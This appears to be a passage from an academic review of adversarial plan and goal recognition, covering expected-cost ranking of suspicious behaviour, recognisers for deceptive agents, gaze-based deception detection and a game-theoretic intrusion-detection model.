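Ranking by expected cost seems more sensible than RESC's strategy when the observer is comparing one harmful explanation with another. Suppose a museum has a vault worth 100 and a gallery worth 90, and a visitor has a probability of 0.01 of heading for the vault, 0.2 for the gallery and 0.79 for the exit. RESC's strategy would put the vault first. The expected costs are 1 for the vault and 18 for the gallery, so expected-cost ranking puts the gallery first.

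The exit comes last, although it is by far the most probable destination, because its harm is 0 and 0.79 × 0 is 0. If the gallery were not an option and the probability of the vault were one in a million, the vault would have an expected harm of 0.0001 and would still rank above the exit. When one explanation is harmful and the other is harmless, ranking by expected harm always puts the harmful one first, as the worst-case assumption does.

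Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's later work on air combat, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (2014), has the same problem. They considered an aircraft whose turn could mean that it was invading the observer's airspace or running away. They calculated the expected costs for three observers, assuming that an aggressive opponent invades with probability 0.8 and a cowardly one with probability 0.3.

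| Cost if it runs away | Cost if it invades | Aggressive opponent: run away / invade | Cowardly opponent: run away / invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 3 |
| −10 | 10 | −2 / 8 | −7 / 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 3 |

RESC would assume an invasion in every case. Ranking by probability times harm gives a different answer only for the cowardly opponent in the bottom row. There, the observer loses as much from a retreat as from an invasion, so the ranking depends only on probability. In the other two rows, a retreat could rank first only if an invasion were impossible.

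They replaced RESC's missile with an invasion because they treated the harm from a missile as infinite. Even the smallest probability of a launch would then give an infinite expected harm, so the missile would rank above any explanation with finite harm.

The ranking also depends on where the observer sets zero on the cost scale. If both costs in the top row were 10 higher, running away would cost 10 and invading would cost 20. For the cowardly opponent, the expected costs would then be 7 and 6, so running away would rank first, even though invading would still cost 10 more than running away. An observer who compares responses avoids this problem, because adding 10 to every loss raises the expected loss of every response by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. The problem comes from ranking explanations by cost without considering what the observer could do about them.

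The observer can solve this problem by responding only when the top expected cost reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the observer in the top row of the table would respond to the aggressive opponent, with an expected cost of 8, and ignore the cowardly one, with an expected cost of 3. The driving test also relied on its threshold. Only lane changes had a cost, and the program could not rule out a lane change because any report could be wrong. A lane change would therefore rank first for both safe and dangerous drivers, and only the size of the total cost could distinguish them.

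For the pilot who loses 30 by evading and 40 in an unanswered attack, the right threshold is 30, the loss from responding. Probability times harm exceeds 30 only when the probability of attack is above 0.75, so this threshold gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka include a threshold in the 2014 system but do not derive it from the loss a response would cause.

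### The cost of stopping an innocent person

*Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe, 2012) includes the harm of false alarms in the decision of an observer who must either stop a person or let them go. If p is the probability that the person is suspicious, the expected harm is p × the harm they would do if let go, and (1 − p) × the harm of stopping an innocent person if stopped. If the first harm is 10 and the second is 1, the two expected harms are equal when p is 1/11, so the observer should stop anyone with a probability above about 0.09. Ignoring the harm of stopping innocent people amounts to setting it to 0, and the observer would then stop anyone with a probability above 0.

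Kaluža and colleagues wanted to detect people whose behaviour becomes suspicious only when the observer considers several events together. They used a simplified version of utility-based plan recognition. For each event, the program compares the expected harm of letting the person go with the expected harm of stopping them. If letting them go is at least as harmful, the program adds that expected harm to the person's score. Otherwise, it subtracts the expected harm of stopping an innocent person. It flags the person if the total exceeds a threshold.

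Kaluža and colleagues tested this on a simulated airport with 100 agents, including ten police or security officers and one suspicious passenger who tried to avoid them. They treated encounters between passengers and officers as the events. They then resampled the data so that one passenger in five was suspicious, and compared several detectors, including a naive Bayes detector, which combines the probabilities of the events as if they were independent and ignores harm.

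The cost-based program and the naive Bayes detector both caught 86 per cent of the suspects when each used the threshold that best balanced missed suspects against false alarms, but 28 per cent of the cost-based program's alarms were false, compared with 42 per cent for naive Bayes. The advantage almost disappeared when Kaluža and colleagues lowered the thresholds until the detectors caught every suspect. The cost-based program then flagged 25.6 per cent of ordinary passengers, and naive Bayes flagged 27 per cent.

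The best detector was a new version in which repeated suspicious events count for more. A half-turn in front of an officer adds little to a passenger's score if it is the first suspicious event, but more if the passenger has already made a full U-turn in front of another officer. Normal events then lower the score, but more slowly for a passenger with several suspicious events. This version flagged 21.7 per cent of ordinary passengers when it caught every suspect.

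Both programs would still flag many innocent people. Before the resampling, each simulation had 89 ordinary passengers and one suspect. At these rates, catching the suspect would mean also flagging about 23 ordinary passengers with the simplified cost-based program and about 19 with the new version. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to those passengers, since a second look at the camera footage is a much smaller burden than a search.

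Kaluža and colleagues also repeated the driving test with 1,000 safe drivers and 100 dangerous ones. They scored the programs by F-measure, which combines the share of dangerous drivers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 when both are perfect. The simplified program scored 0.54 with 25 observations of each driver. It needed 125 observations to reach 0.947, while the new version reached 1.

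By the same measure, the original test scored about 0.995 with only 20 observations. Having more safe drivers explains little of the difference. If the program had still caught every dangerous driver and flagged 1 per cent of safe ones, it would have scored about 0.95. The simplification probably matters more, because the simplified program classes any apparent lane change as dangerous, and one wrong report can make a safe driver appear to change lanes and then change back. The repeat is therefore better evidence about the simplified program than about the original, but it does show how much the reported accuracy depends on the details of the test.

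### Behaviour that fits no known plan

Expected-cost ranking can consider only explanations in the plan library, so a harmful plan missing from the library has no posterior probability or cost. In the 2014 chapter, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that there are very few recorded examples of people preparing terrorist attacks in airport terminals, and that nobody can list all the ways an attacker might behave.

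They therefore added a test for anomalous behaviour. If no explanation in the library fits the observations, the system reports an anomaly. Otherwise, it calculates the expected costs and reports suspicious behaviour when the highest cost reaches the threshold. The symbolic recogniser can carry out the anomaly test by itself, since it only has to check whether any explanation remains.

The test of the anomaly detector used a library of normal walking paths, each recorded as the sequence of floor squares a person crossed. Neighbouring squares overlapped slightly because two people rarely walk in exactly the same place. A larger overlap makes the detector more tolerant.

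One experiment used 100 noisy copies of a path from a collection of research videos as examples of normal behaviour. The detector then had to identify 100 copies of a path that curved differently near the end. With an overlap of 11 to 15 centimetres, it caught every copy of the different path and flagged none of the normal ones. These scores don't measure timing. With an overlap of less than 12 centimetres, the average alarm came before the person had done anything abnormal, so some correct alarms were not based on evidence. An overlap of 16 centimetres gave the best timing, with 1 per cent of alarms too early and 1 per cent too late.

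Another test used data from a commercial tracking system. The detector was trained on most of a set of 164 normal paths and tested on the rest, and this was repeated until every path had been tested. On average, it wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the normal paths. It also detected one person who made a U-turn and another who stood still for a long time, but two examples are too few to estimate how many anomalies it would miss.

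The anomaly detector makes the system more cautious, and expected-cost ranking does not control this added caution. Someone taking an unusual path may be an attacker or may be lost. The detector assigns no probability or cost to either possibility, and Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to measure confidence in an anomaly. The observer therefore cannot compare an anomaly with a suspicion with an expected cost of 4.

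### Agents who know about the observer

In the 2014 chapter, "adversarial" plan recognition means that the agent's goals conflict with the observer's, but the method assumes keyhole recognition. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka made the same assumption in 2007 and left the problem of agents who change their behaviour to future work.

Expected-cost ranking needs this assumption because an agent who knows the threshold can stay below it, as an attacker can with the expected-loss pilot. Suppose an airport sets the threshold at 3, so that the bending passenger, with an expected cost of 4, sets off an alarm. A passenger who wants to abandon a bag could go to the baggage carousel, where picking up bags is more common. If the library gives picking up a probability of 0.6 there instead of 0.3, the posterior probability of putting a bag down falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The expected cost falls to 2.5,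 and the system raises no alarm. A system that assumed the worst would still raise one, but it would also raise one for every other passenger who bent down at the carousel.

The symbolic recogniser saves time by dropping explanations that do not fit the agent's behaviour. But if the agent may be acting innocently because someone is watching, innocent behaviour no longer rules out a harmful plan. The recogniser could then safely drop very few explanations, and the 2014 chapter warns that the amount of computation could grow enormously.

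The simulated passengers who avoided police officers were reacting to being watched, but they were not trying to fool the detector. Avoiding the officers gave them away. Kaluža and colleagues accept that a highly trained person might behave normally near an officer, and so produce few of the events their detectors depend on.

Researchers have since studied agents who conceal their goals more skilfully, but nobody seems to have tested expected-cost ranking against people who know how it works. Masters and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier work on recognising suspicious behaviour, including the 2014 chapter, had assumed keyhole recognition. They designed agents that hide their intentions and showed them to human observers, but left building an automated recogniser for later.

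*Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* describes tests with deceptive human players, using data from 30 people in a navigation game and 40 in the competitive game Ticket to Ride. Its models use a player's eye movements to detect deception and adjust their estimate of the player's goal. One model gave promising results in both studies compared with the best earlier model. Better estimates could improve the posterior probabilities used to rank suspicions by expected harm, but the observer would still have to decide how harmful each goal was and when to respond.

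Another approach is to lower the recogniser's confidence in all its estimates when behaviour looks deceptive. But an agent can adapt to any fixed rule, and the observer can adapt in return. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must deceive an observer that can learn. When both sides adapt, the posteriors depend partly on how the observer uses them, which is the reason to treat the problem as a game and work out both sides' strategies together.

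## Recognisers that lose confidence when behaviour looks deceptive

An agent that knows how the observer calculates the posterior over its goals can manipulate the result, as the agent on the street grid did by walking to B before going on to its true goal, A. The cost-based formula assumes that agents avoid wasted effort, and it keeps that assumption even when an agent's route is clearly wasteful.

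Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, designed a recogniser that checks this assumption against the agent's path. The more effort the agent has wasted, the closer together the recogniser moves the probabilities of the candidate goals. They had in mind agents who are deceptive, drunk or mad, and agents whose preferences the observer does not know. They also suggest that an observer could treat a sharp drop in confidence as a sign of possible deception. A journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, appeared in 2021.

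### Measuring wasted effort

Masters and Sardina look for effort that would be wasted whichever candidate goal the agent had, because an observer who does not know the agent's goal cannot compare its path with the best route there. If a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, heating the oven is wasted effort because it helps with none of them. Peeling potatoes would be wasted if the cook wanted fried eggs, but the observer cannot rule out boiled potatoes.

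Let c(g) be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to goal g, and c(o, g) the cost of the cheapest route to g that includes everything observed so far. The rationality measure is

RM = max over all g of c(g) / c(o, g)

It equals 1 as long as the agent's path could be the beginning of a cheapest route to at least one goal, and it falls towards 0 as the agent wastes more effort. The posterior is

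P(g) ∝ exp(−β[c(o, g) − c(g)]), where β = RM^γ

Here β again measures how closely the observer expects the agent to keep to low-cost routes, but β now depends on the agent's behaviour. The designer chooses a positive number γ, and a higher γ makes confidence fall faster. When β is 1, the formula gives the same posteriors as the one that uses only the agent's current position. The agent's history therefore affects the posterior only through β.

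On the street grid, each goal is 12 blocks from the start and B is 8 blocks from A. With γ at 2, an agent that visits B on its way to A produces these figures:

| Position of the agent | RM | β | Probability of B with β fixed at 1 | Probability of B with β = RM² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At B | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| 2 blocks beyond B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 blocks beyond B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
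| 6 blocks beyond B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| At A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |

The measure gives no warning while the agent is walking to B, since an agent bound for B would take the same path. Once the agent leaves B, the recogniser becomes less sure of B, but B remains the more probable goal until the midpoint. After that, the lost confidence makes the recogniser slower to settle on A. Masters and Sardina prove that β does not change the order of the goals when the priors are equal, so their recogniser cannot pick out the true goal any earlier. They left for later work how to restore confidence when an agent's behaviour no longer seems erratic.

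### Loops and zigzags

Masters and Sardina compared their formula with two others on a small grid with three goals. In one example, the agent sets off directly towards goal 1 and then walks in loops that return to the same spot. The loops carry no information about the goal, yet Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives goal 1 a higher probability after each one. With β at 0.1, that probability rises from 0.42 on the agent's first visit to the spot to 0.48 on its tenth.

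The cause is the 1 in the denominator of that formula, which gives each goal a score of 1/(1 + eˣ), where x is β times the cost difference. The 1 reduces the leading goal's score the most, because that goal has the smallest x. Each loop adds the same amount to every x, so the 1 matters less and the leading goal's probability rises. Masters and Sardina leave out the 1. With γ at 2, their formula gives goal 1 a probability of 0.98 on the first visit, 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, which is about one in three.

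The other formula, by Mor Vered and colleagues, scores each goal by c(g)/c(o, g), the ratio that Masters and Sardina borrowed for their rationality measure. The more effort the agent wastes, the more this formula favours the goal that takes the most effort to reach.

In another example, the agent zigzags between goals 1 and 3. At three successive points, Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with β fixed at 1, ranks goal 3 first with a probability of 0.98, then goal 1 with more than 0.99, then goal 3 again with 0.61. Masters and Sardina's formula gives the leading goal 0.63, 0.60 and 0.36 at the same points.

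These calculations cover a few chosen paths and do not test accuracy. Masters and Sardina also overstate how reliably the probabilities even out. They claim this happens whenever one path costs more than another for every goal, but it is certain only when the extra cost is the same for every goal. On the street grid, if an agent walks eight blocks north, A and B are tied at 0.5. If it instead walks a block south, returns and then walks a block west, it has wasted effort whichever goal it wants, but the formula gives A a probability of 0.81.

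### How flattening changes expected-cost ranking

Suppose three candidate goals would cause harm of 100, 20 and 0. Their ranking by expected harm can change when the recogniser makes their posterior probabilities more even.

| Harm | Posterior | Expected cost | Flattened posterior | Expected cost after flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.33 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
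| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The goal with a harm of 20 ranks first before flattening, but the goal with a harm of 100 ranks first afterwards. When every goal has the same posterior probability, ranking by probability times harm is the same as ranking by harm alone, so the observer has adopted the worst-case assumption without choosing to.

The order changes well before the posteriors are equal. The middle goal starts out 18 times as probable as the most harmful one. If the agent wastes effort in a way that adds the same cost to every goal, this ratio becomes 18 to the power β. The most harmful goal ranks first once the ratio drops below 5, which happens when β drops below 0.56. With γ at 2, this requires behaviour that costs about a third more than necessary even for the best-fitting goal. With γ at 1, the figure is about 80 per cent. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much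 effort the agent must waste before the observer assumes the worst.

This result also depends on equal priors, because flattening removes the evidence from behaviour and leaves what the observer believed beforehand. If one agent in 1,000 pursues the most harmful goal and half pursue the middle one, complete flattening gives those goals expected harms of 0.1 and 10, so the middle goal still ranks first.

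Returning to the priors makes sense if agents with harmful and harmless goals are equally likely to behave erratically. But an agent with a harmful goal usually has more reason to hide it, so erratic behaviour may itself be evidence of a harmful goal, and returning to the priors discards that evidence. An observer who knew how often each kind of agent behaves erratically could do better by using those frequencies to calculate the posterior.

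A new ranking does not always change the response, either. The pilot who evades only when the probability of attack is above 0.75 would still carry on, because flattening can raise a low probability of attack to at most 0.5. That limit depends on how many goals the pilot lists. If the pilot counted three possible destinations for a departing aircraft instead of one, complete flattening would put the probability of attack at 0.25.

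### Deceiving an observer who expects inefficiency

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, approach the problem from the agent's side. Their agent knows how the observer makes predictions and plans the most misleading path it can. A fixed parameter, α, sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. The observer assumes that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost divided by α, so 1/α plays the role of β.

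The observer expects a perfectly efficient agent when α is close to 0, and one that moves at random as α grows without limit. In that limit, an observer with equal priors considers every goal equally probable whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot mislead it. The agent gains nothing from a detour and takes a shortest path to its true goal.

Savas and colleagues show the change on a grid with one true goal and one decoy, where each move costs 10. When α is 1 or less, the agent can exaggerate just by avoiding squares on the shortest paths to its true goal. As α increases, small deviations are no longer enough, so the agent moves closer to the decoy. When α reaches 20, it stops trying to deceive and goes straight to its goal.

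The observer can no longer be misled, because it has stopped learning anything from the agent's movements. It treats a straight path to one goal as no more informative than a random walk, so it cannot take advantage of the path. If it began to trust straight paths again, an agent that knew this would return to deception.

In Masters and Sardina's recogniser, β depends on what the agent has done, which gives the agent another way to interfere. The agent can keep β at 1 by taking an efficient path to a decoy, or lower it by wasting effort. In their example, two loops at the start reduce β to 0.12. A harmless agent could use such loops to make the observer assume the worst, though it would have to walk further.

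A deadline can also discourage deception, even when the observer still uses the path to infer the goal. Savas and colleagues planned routes through Manhattan using recorded traffic speeds. When the agent needed at least an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 30 minutes, it took a shortest route. When the limit was 40 minutes, it headed for the decoy before turning to its true goal.

Human observers seem to expect agents to act efficiently. Savas and colleagues showed 320 people part of a path through a grid with obstacles and asked which of two goals the agent was heading for. The path their method planned led to wrong answers about ten times as often as a shortest path did.

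### Human observers who become more certain

A person watching an erratic agent may become more certain of its goal. Masters and colleagues' extended goal recognition models what a fallible human observer would come to believe, allowing for confirmation bias, limited attention and forgetting. A deceptive agent could use this model in its planning.

To represent confirmation bias, the model uses the posterior after each observation as the prior for the next. It also redefines β, which is 1 when the agent's latest move lies on an optimal route to the goal the observer already favours, and lower when it does not. The observer therefore gives full weight to moves that confirm its belief and little weight to surprising ones.

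Masters and colleagues apply this to an agent that zigzags between goals 3 and 1 and finally arrives at goal 2. The modelled observer leans towards goal 3 early on, gives it a probability of 0.96 by the fifth observation, and still gives it 0.96 when the agent is standing at goal 2. Under an ordinary cost-based formula with β at 0.1, the most probable goal changes with almost every turn, but the formula correctly ranks goal 2 highest at the end, with a probability of 0.49.

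The model's updating is wrong under probability theory because it counts early observations repeatedly. At every step, it scores the whole remembered path and multiplies the result by the previous posterior. Masters and colleagues accept that such reasoning may be erroneous, but they want to predict human errors rather than avoid them.

Limited attention further hampers the modelled observer. When two events happen at once, the observer remembers only the one with the higher product of intensity and relevance. Relevance reuses the rationality measure, so an event counts as relevant if it continues an efficient path to some known goal. The observer therefore tends to overlook behaviour that fits no goal, whereas such behaviour makes Masters and Sardina's recogniser lose confidence.

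A deceptive agent can exploit this by staging a decoy. In one example, an agent takes an indirect path to goal 2 while arranging for the observer to see movements along a perfect path to goal 3. Over three steps, the decoy movements each have a relevance of 1, while the real movements have relevances of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58. If both are equally noticeable, the observer remembers only the decoy and gives goal 3 a probability of 0.99 when the agent reaches goal 2.

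Both examples are calculations, not experiments with people. If they are roughly right, a recogniser that spreads probability more evenly across the possible goals could be a useful check on a human observer, because its confidence would be low when the person felt sure.

### Clumsy agents and efficient deceivers

The rationality measure detects wasted movement, whether or not the agent is being deceptive. An honest agent on the street grid might walk four blocks south by mistake, come back, and then take a shortest route to A. It would waste eight blocks, as many as the agent that faked a trip to B, and its rationality measure would also fall to 0.6.

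After this agent has walked eight blocks north and two west, the formula with β fixed at 1 gives A a probability of 0.98, while Masters and Sardina's formula, with γ at 2, gives it 0.81. If B would cause 100 units of harm, switching to the second formula raises the expected harm from about 2 to 19. An observer who raises an alarm at 10 would then do so over someone who had only taken a wrong turn.

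A skilled deceiver may hardly affect the rationality measure. An agent that walks eight blocks due north keeps A and B tied while its measure stays at 1. The best hiding strategy that Masters and Sardina tested on game maps produced paths that were on average 15 per cent longer than the shortest. On a path of that length, the measure never drops below 0.87, and with γ at 2 the recogniser's β stays above 0.75. Both agents look much less suspicious than the honest agent who took a wrong turn.

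Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, discuss evidence that people often recognised the goals of far-from-optimal movements quickly and correctly, and were slower with optimal ones. They hypothesise that people match what they see to plans they already know, which would mean that a familiar detour can be as informative as a direct route.

More recently, *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives a recogniser similar knowledge by training it on examples. The paper describes a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north. When this person sets off to the east, a recogniser that assumes only that people take efficient routes considers the grocery store and the workplace equally likely, but one that knows the habit favours the workplace. GRAIL learns a separate model of behaviour for each candidate goal from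 recorded journeys to that goal, then picks the goal whose model best matches the new observations.

Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a grid where the agent made needless turns before each action. With six candidate goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, the best version of GRAIL had an F-measure of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for an older recogniser trained on efficient behaviour. But with two goals and 10 per cent of the path visible, the older recogniser scored 0.83 and the best version of GRAIL 0.80.

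This approach could reduce false alarms over honest agents whose habits the observer has recorded. But Elhadad and colleagues designed it for agents that are noisy or have consistent preferences, not for agents trying to mislead. An observer could perhaps train it on past deceptive journeys once their destinations were known, but a deceiver could then change tactics.

### Evidence from eye movements

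The models in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* use a player's gaze, rather than their path, as evidence of deception. An eye tracker records each fixation, a moment when the player's eyes rest on one spot. An earlier gaze model raised a goal's probability when the player looked at it longer or more often, so a player could mislead the model by staring at a decoy.

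The newer models reduce the weight of any goal that the player looks at for suspiciously long. A typical fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds. The weight for a looking time of d milliseconds is

h(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × (d − 350)))

which gives 0.92 at 300 milliseconds, 0.5 at 350 and 0.08 at 400. The models also give some credit to other goals in the player's field of view, since a player can watch the true goal out of the corner of an eye. Whereas β applies to all goals at once, this weight applies to each goal separately. Lowering the weight of a decoy can therefore raise the probability of the true goal.

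In the first of two studies, 30 people steered a vehicle with an important passenger across maps with three to six possible destinations. Each person played three rounds of ten maps. In the first round, players simply drove to the goal. In the second, they chose paths that would deceive an observer. Before the third, the researchers said they would use an eye tracker to infer players' goals, so that players could mislead with their eyes as well. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the true goal.

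| Model | Honest path, natural gaze | Deceptive path, natural gaze | Deceptive path, deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Movement only, flattened | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Earlier gaze model with movement | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| New gaze model with movement | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| New gaze model with flattened movement | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The flattened models used Masters and Sardina's formula with γ at 1. Flattening lowered the probability assigned to the true goal in every round, including the two with deceptive paths. The researchers explain that flattening can even out the probabilities but cannot identify the true goal. Their new gaze model was much harder to mislead with deceptive eye movements than the earlier one. It was no more accurate overall than the model that used movement alone, but it settled on the correct goal sooner.

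The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride in pairs, a board game in which players claim train routes between cities and can block each other's routes. One player's gaze appeared on the opponent's screen. In one condition the player was unaware of this, and in the other the player knew and tried to mislead the opponent. The routes that players later claimed received an average probability of 0.54 from the new gaze model with movement when players were unaware, and 0.59 when they were trying to deceive. The earlier gaze model with movement gave 0.49 and 0.45, and movement alone gave 0.20 and 0.12. Flattening the movement data made no difference.

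Gaze probably helped more in Ticket to Ride because the task was harder. Players had to keep looking at the several routes they were planning across a continent, which revealed their plans, whereas a player in the navigation game could memorise one square and then avoid looking at it.

Eye movements do not expose every deception. In the navigation game, players' gaze stayed about as close to the vehicle on deceptive paths as on honest ones. It moved farther from the vehicle only in the third round, when players were also trying to deceive with their eyes. A player who takes a misleading path but watches the vehicle normally would therefore pass this test.

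Honest players can also look suspicious. The researchers justify the 350-millisecond threshold by the length of a typical fixation, but their formula uses the total time a player looks at a goal, so several ordinary glances can exceed it. In the honest round, the new gaze model without movement data gave the true goal an average probability of 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the earlier model, which took players' eye movements at face value.

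## A network-security game solved for both sides

An observer who always guards the most valuable target is easy to exploit. In the museum example, the guard could avoid this by standing in a corridor between the two rooms. When no such compromise is available, the observer can get a similar effect by choosing at random which target to guard.

Suppose an agent will attack one of two targets, A or B, and the observer can guard only one. The observer loses 100 if an attack on A succeeds and 90 if an attack on B succeeds, and a guard stops any attack on the target it protects. If p is the probability of guarding A, the observer's expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) when the agent attacks A and 90 × p when it attacks B. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens when p is 10/19, or about 0.53.

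| Observer's strategy | Expected loss if the agent attacks A | Expected loss if the agent attacks B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Always guard B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Guard A half the time | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Guard A with probability 10/19 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

The agent also has to be unpredictable, so in equilibrium it attacks A with probability 9/19 and B with probability 10/19. If it attacked A more often than that, the observer could reduce the loss by always guarding A. An observer who assumed that the agent was heading for A, the more valuable target, would therefore be wrong slightly more than half the time. Ranking the targets by expected harm does not help either, because probability times harm is 47.4 for both.

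Random guarding works only if the agent must choose a target before it sees where the guard is. The figure of 47.4 is an average. In equilibrium, about half of all attacks succeed, and the observer loses 90 or 100 from each of those.

### Plans, sensors and payoffs

*Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, by Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), applies this kind of reasoning to an agent that carries out a plan step by step. They note that earlier programs for recognising hostile plans allowed for missing observations but treated them as accidental. An agent that wants to avoid detection will choose actions that are hard to see, and the observer may be able to choose where to look. In their main example, the agent attacks a computer network and the observer is the network's intrusion detection system.

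At each step, the agent chooses its next action while the observer chooses a setting for its sensors. Every setting has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each report for each action. For example, a setting might identify a certain action correctly 90 per cent of the time and produce various wrong reports the other 10 per cent. The observer sees the reports but not the actions, and the agent sees neither the reports nor the settings. Both know all the possible plans, their values and the confusion matrices.

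The game ends when the agent completes a plan. Its payoff is

payoff = g / (1 + k)

where g is the value of the plan if the observer detects nothing, and k is the number of actions that the observer identifies correctly. A plan worth 86 pays 43 if the observer identifies one action and 28.7 if it identifies two, so the first detection does the most damage. Lisý and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever the agent gains, the observer loses. They argue that this is natural when the plans the observer most needs to detect are the ones the agent most wants to hide.

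The formula makes the agent bolder than many real attackers would be. An agent that the observer identifies at all five steps of a plan still keeps a sixth of its value, so it never has a reason to stay away. The game also has no harmless agents and does not penalize the observer for a wrong report. A real intrusion detection system watches many ordinary users for every attacker, and this game gives no measure of how often the system would accuse them.

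### Searching for both players' strategies

One way to solve such a game is to set out every course it could take as a tree. Each step adds three levels to the tree, for the agent's action, the observer's setting and the report. If each player has five choices at every step and the game lasts ten steps, the tree has 30 levels and a size of more than 10²⁰, which is far too large to search.

Lisý and colleagues give each player a separate tree containing only what that player can know. The agent learns nothing during the game, so its tree contains only its possible plans, and its size is below 10⁷. The observer's tree alternates between settings and reports, and its size is below 10¹⁴. The two trees keep all the information in the original game, because a path through one and a path of the same length through the other together determine the course of the game.

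The observer's tree is still too large to search completely, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many simulated games and gradually favours the choices that have worked well. In each game, the program selects a plan from the agent's tree and settings from the observer's tree, draws the reports at random from the confusion matrices, and records the resulting payoff along both paths. The two simulated players adapt to each other. If the observer favours a setting that catches noisy actions, quiet plans begin to score better, which gives the observer a reason to look for quiet actions.

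During the real game, the program continues this search after every report. It also keeps a list of the points the agent has most probably reached in its tree of plans, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(action | report) ∝ P(report | action) × P(action)

The last term is the probability that a rational agent would take the action, which comes from the simulated games. The observer therefore doesn't need to assume that all plans are equally likely at the outset, or that the agent takes the most efficient route. But the list has a fixed length, so an agent may drop off it after taking an action to which the search assigns a very low probability.

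### An attack on a simulated network

In the experiment, the attacker had 12 possible actions, such as scanning the network or guessing a password by brute force. These could form more than 150,000 plans, with values from 0 to 120. The observer had three sensor settings, each best at detecting actions that produce a high, medium or low volume of network traffic. The sensors were right 90, 60 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on the setting and the action.

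Lisý and colleagues ran the search for ten minutes and chose five plans that the simulated attacker used relatively often. Their shares of the samples ranged from just over 1 per cent to 30 per cent. In one of the five, the attacker emails malware to the network's users, gains access to some of their computers, and scans the private network for a server running a particular service. It then tries to find out the service's version so that it can choose a suitable exploit.

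Of the five plans, the simulated attacker used the most valuable one, worth 93, least often. That plan included flooding a service with traffic, which probably makes it easier to detect. The plan the attacker used most often was worth only 86 but included no high-traffic actions. An observer who assumed the worst would have expected the least-used of the five plans.

The program then tried to recognise each plan 200 times, with two minutes of computation per step. Lisý and colleagues compared it with observers that always used the same setting, with one that chose settings at random, and with one that knew the plan in advance and always chose the setting most likely to identify the next action. Averaged over the five plans, the attacker gained significantly less against the program than against the fixed or random settings, and only slightly more than against the observer that knew the plan.

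The comparison was not quite even. For the other observers, an action counted as detected only if the sensor reported it correctly. The program's payoff depended instead on the action it calculated to be most probable, which could differ from the sensor's report. Its advantage therefore came partly from interpreting the reports, not only from choosing better settings. Giving every observer the same method of interpretation could separate the two effects.

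The program ranked the true plan first in 38.6 per cent of runs, and that plan's median rank was fifth out of more than 150,000. The test used only five plans, each in a fifth of the runs, so an observer who ignored every report and always named the same one of those five would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

The program did best against the two most frequent plans and worst against the least frequent one. This suggests its performance depends on attackers behaving as its search predicts. All five plans came from that search, so the experiment shows little about attackers who reason differently.

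### Ruling out the likeliest plan

A smaller example shows how much assuming rationality can change the observer's conclusion. Plans A, B and C are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the agent. The observer starts with equal priors and, after watching the agent, assigns the plans posteriors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An observer who goes by probability alone concludes that the agent is carrying out C. Multiplying each posterior by the plan's value gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5, so C still comes first.

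Lisý and colleagues choose B. They reason that a rational agent would never choose a plan worth 7 when one worth 9 is available, so they exclude C before considering the observations. That leaves posteriors of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

In a zero-sum game, the plans worth most to the agent also do the most harm to the observer, so this observer assumes the worst and uses the evidence only to choose between two equally harmful plans. Tambe and Rosenbloom defended their worst-case strategy by saying that a hostile opponent was likely to choose the most harmful manoeuvre, whereas this observer treats that choice as certain.

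But the example leaves out detection, which is the reason for having a game. Suppose that each plan consists of one action and the observer can watch for only one plan at a time. If the observer is watching for the agent's plan, it detects the plan with probability d, and detection halves the payoff, as in the formula above. If the agent uses only A and B, the observer watches for each of them half the time, and either plan has an expected payoff of 9 × (1 − d/4). The observer never watches for C, so C has the full payoff of 7, which is better for the agent when d is above 8/9.

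The result also depends on whether the observer sometimes detects a plan it is not watching for:

| Chance of detecting a watched plan | Chance of detecting an unwatched plan | Expected payoff of A or B | Expected payoff of C | Does the agent ever use C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 7.65 | 7 | No |
| 90% | 0% | 6.98 | 7 | Yes |
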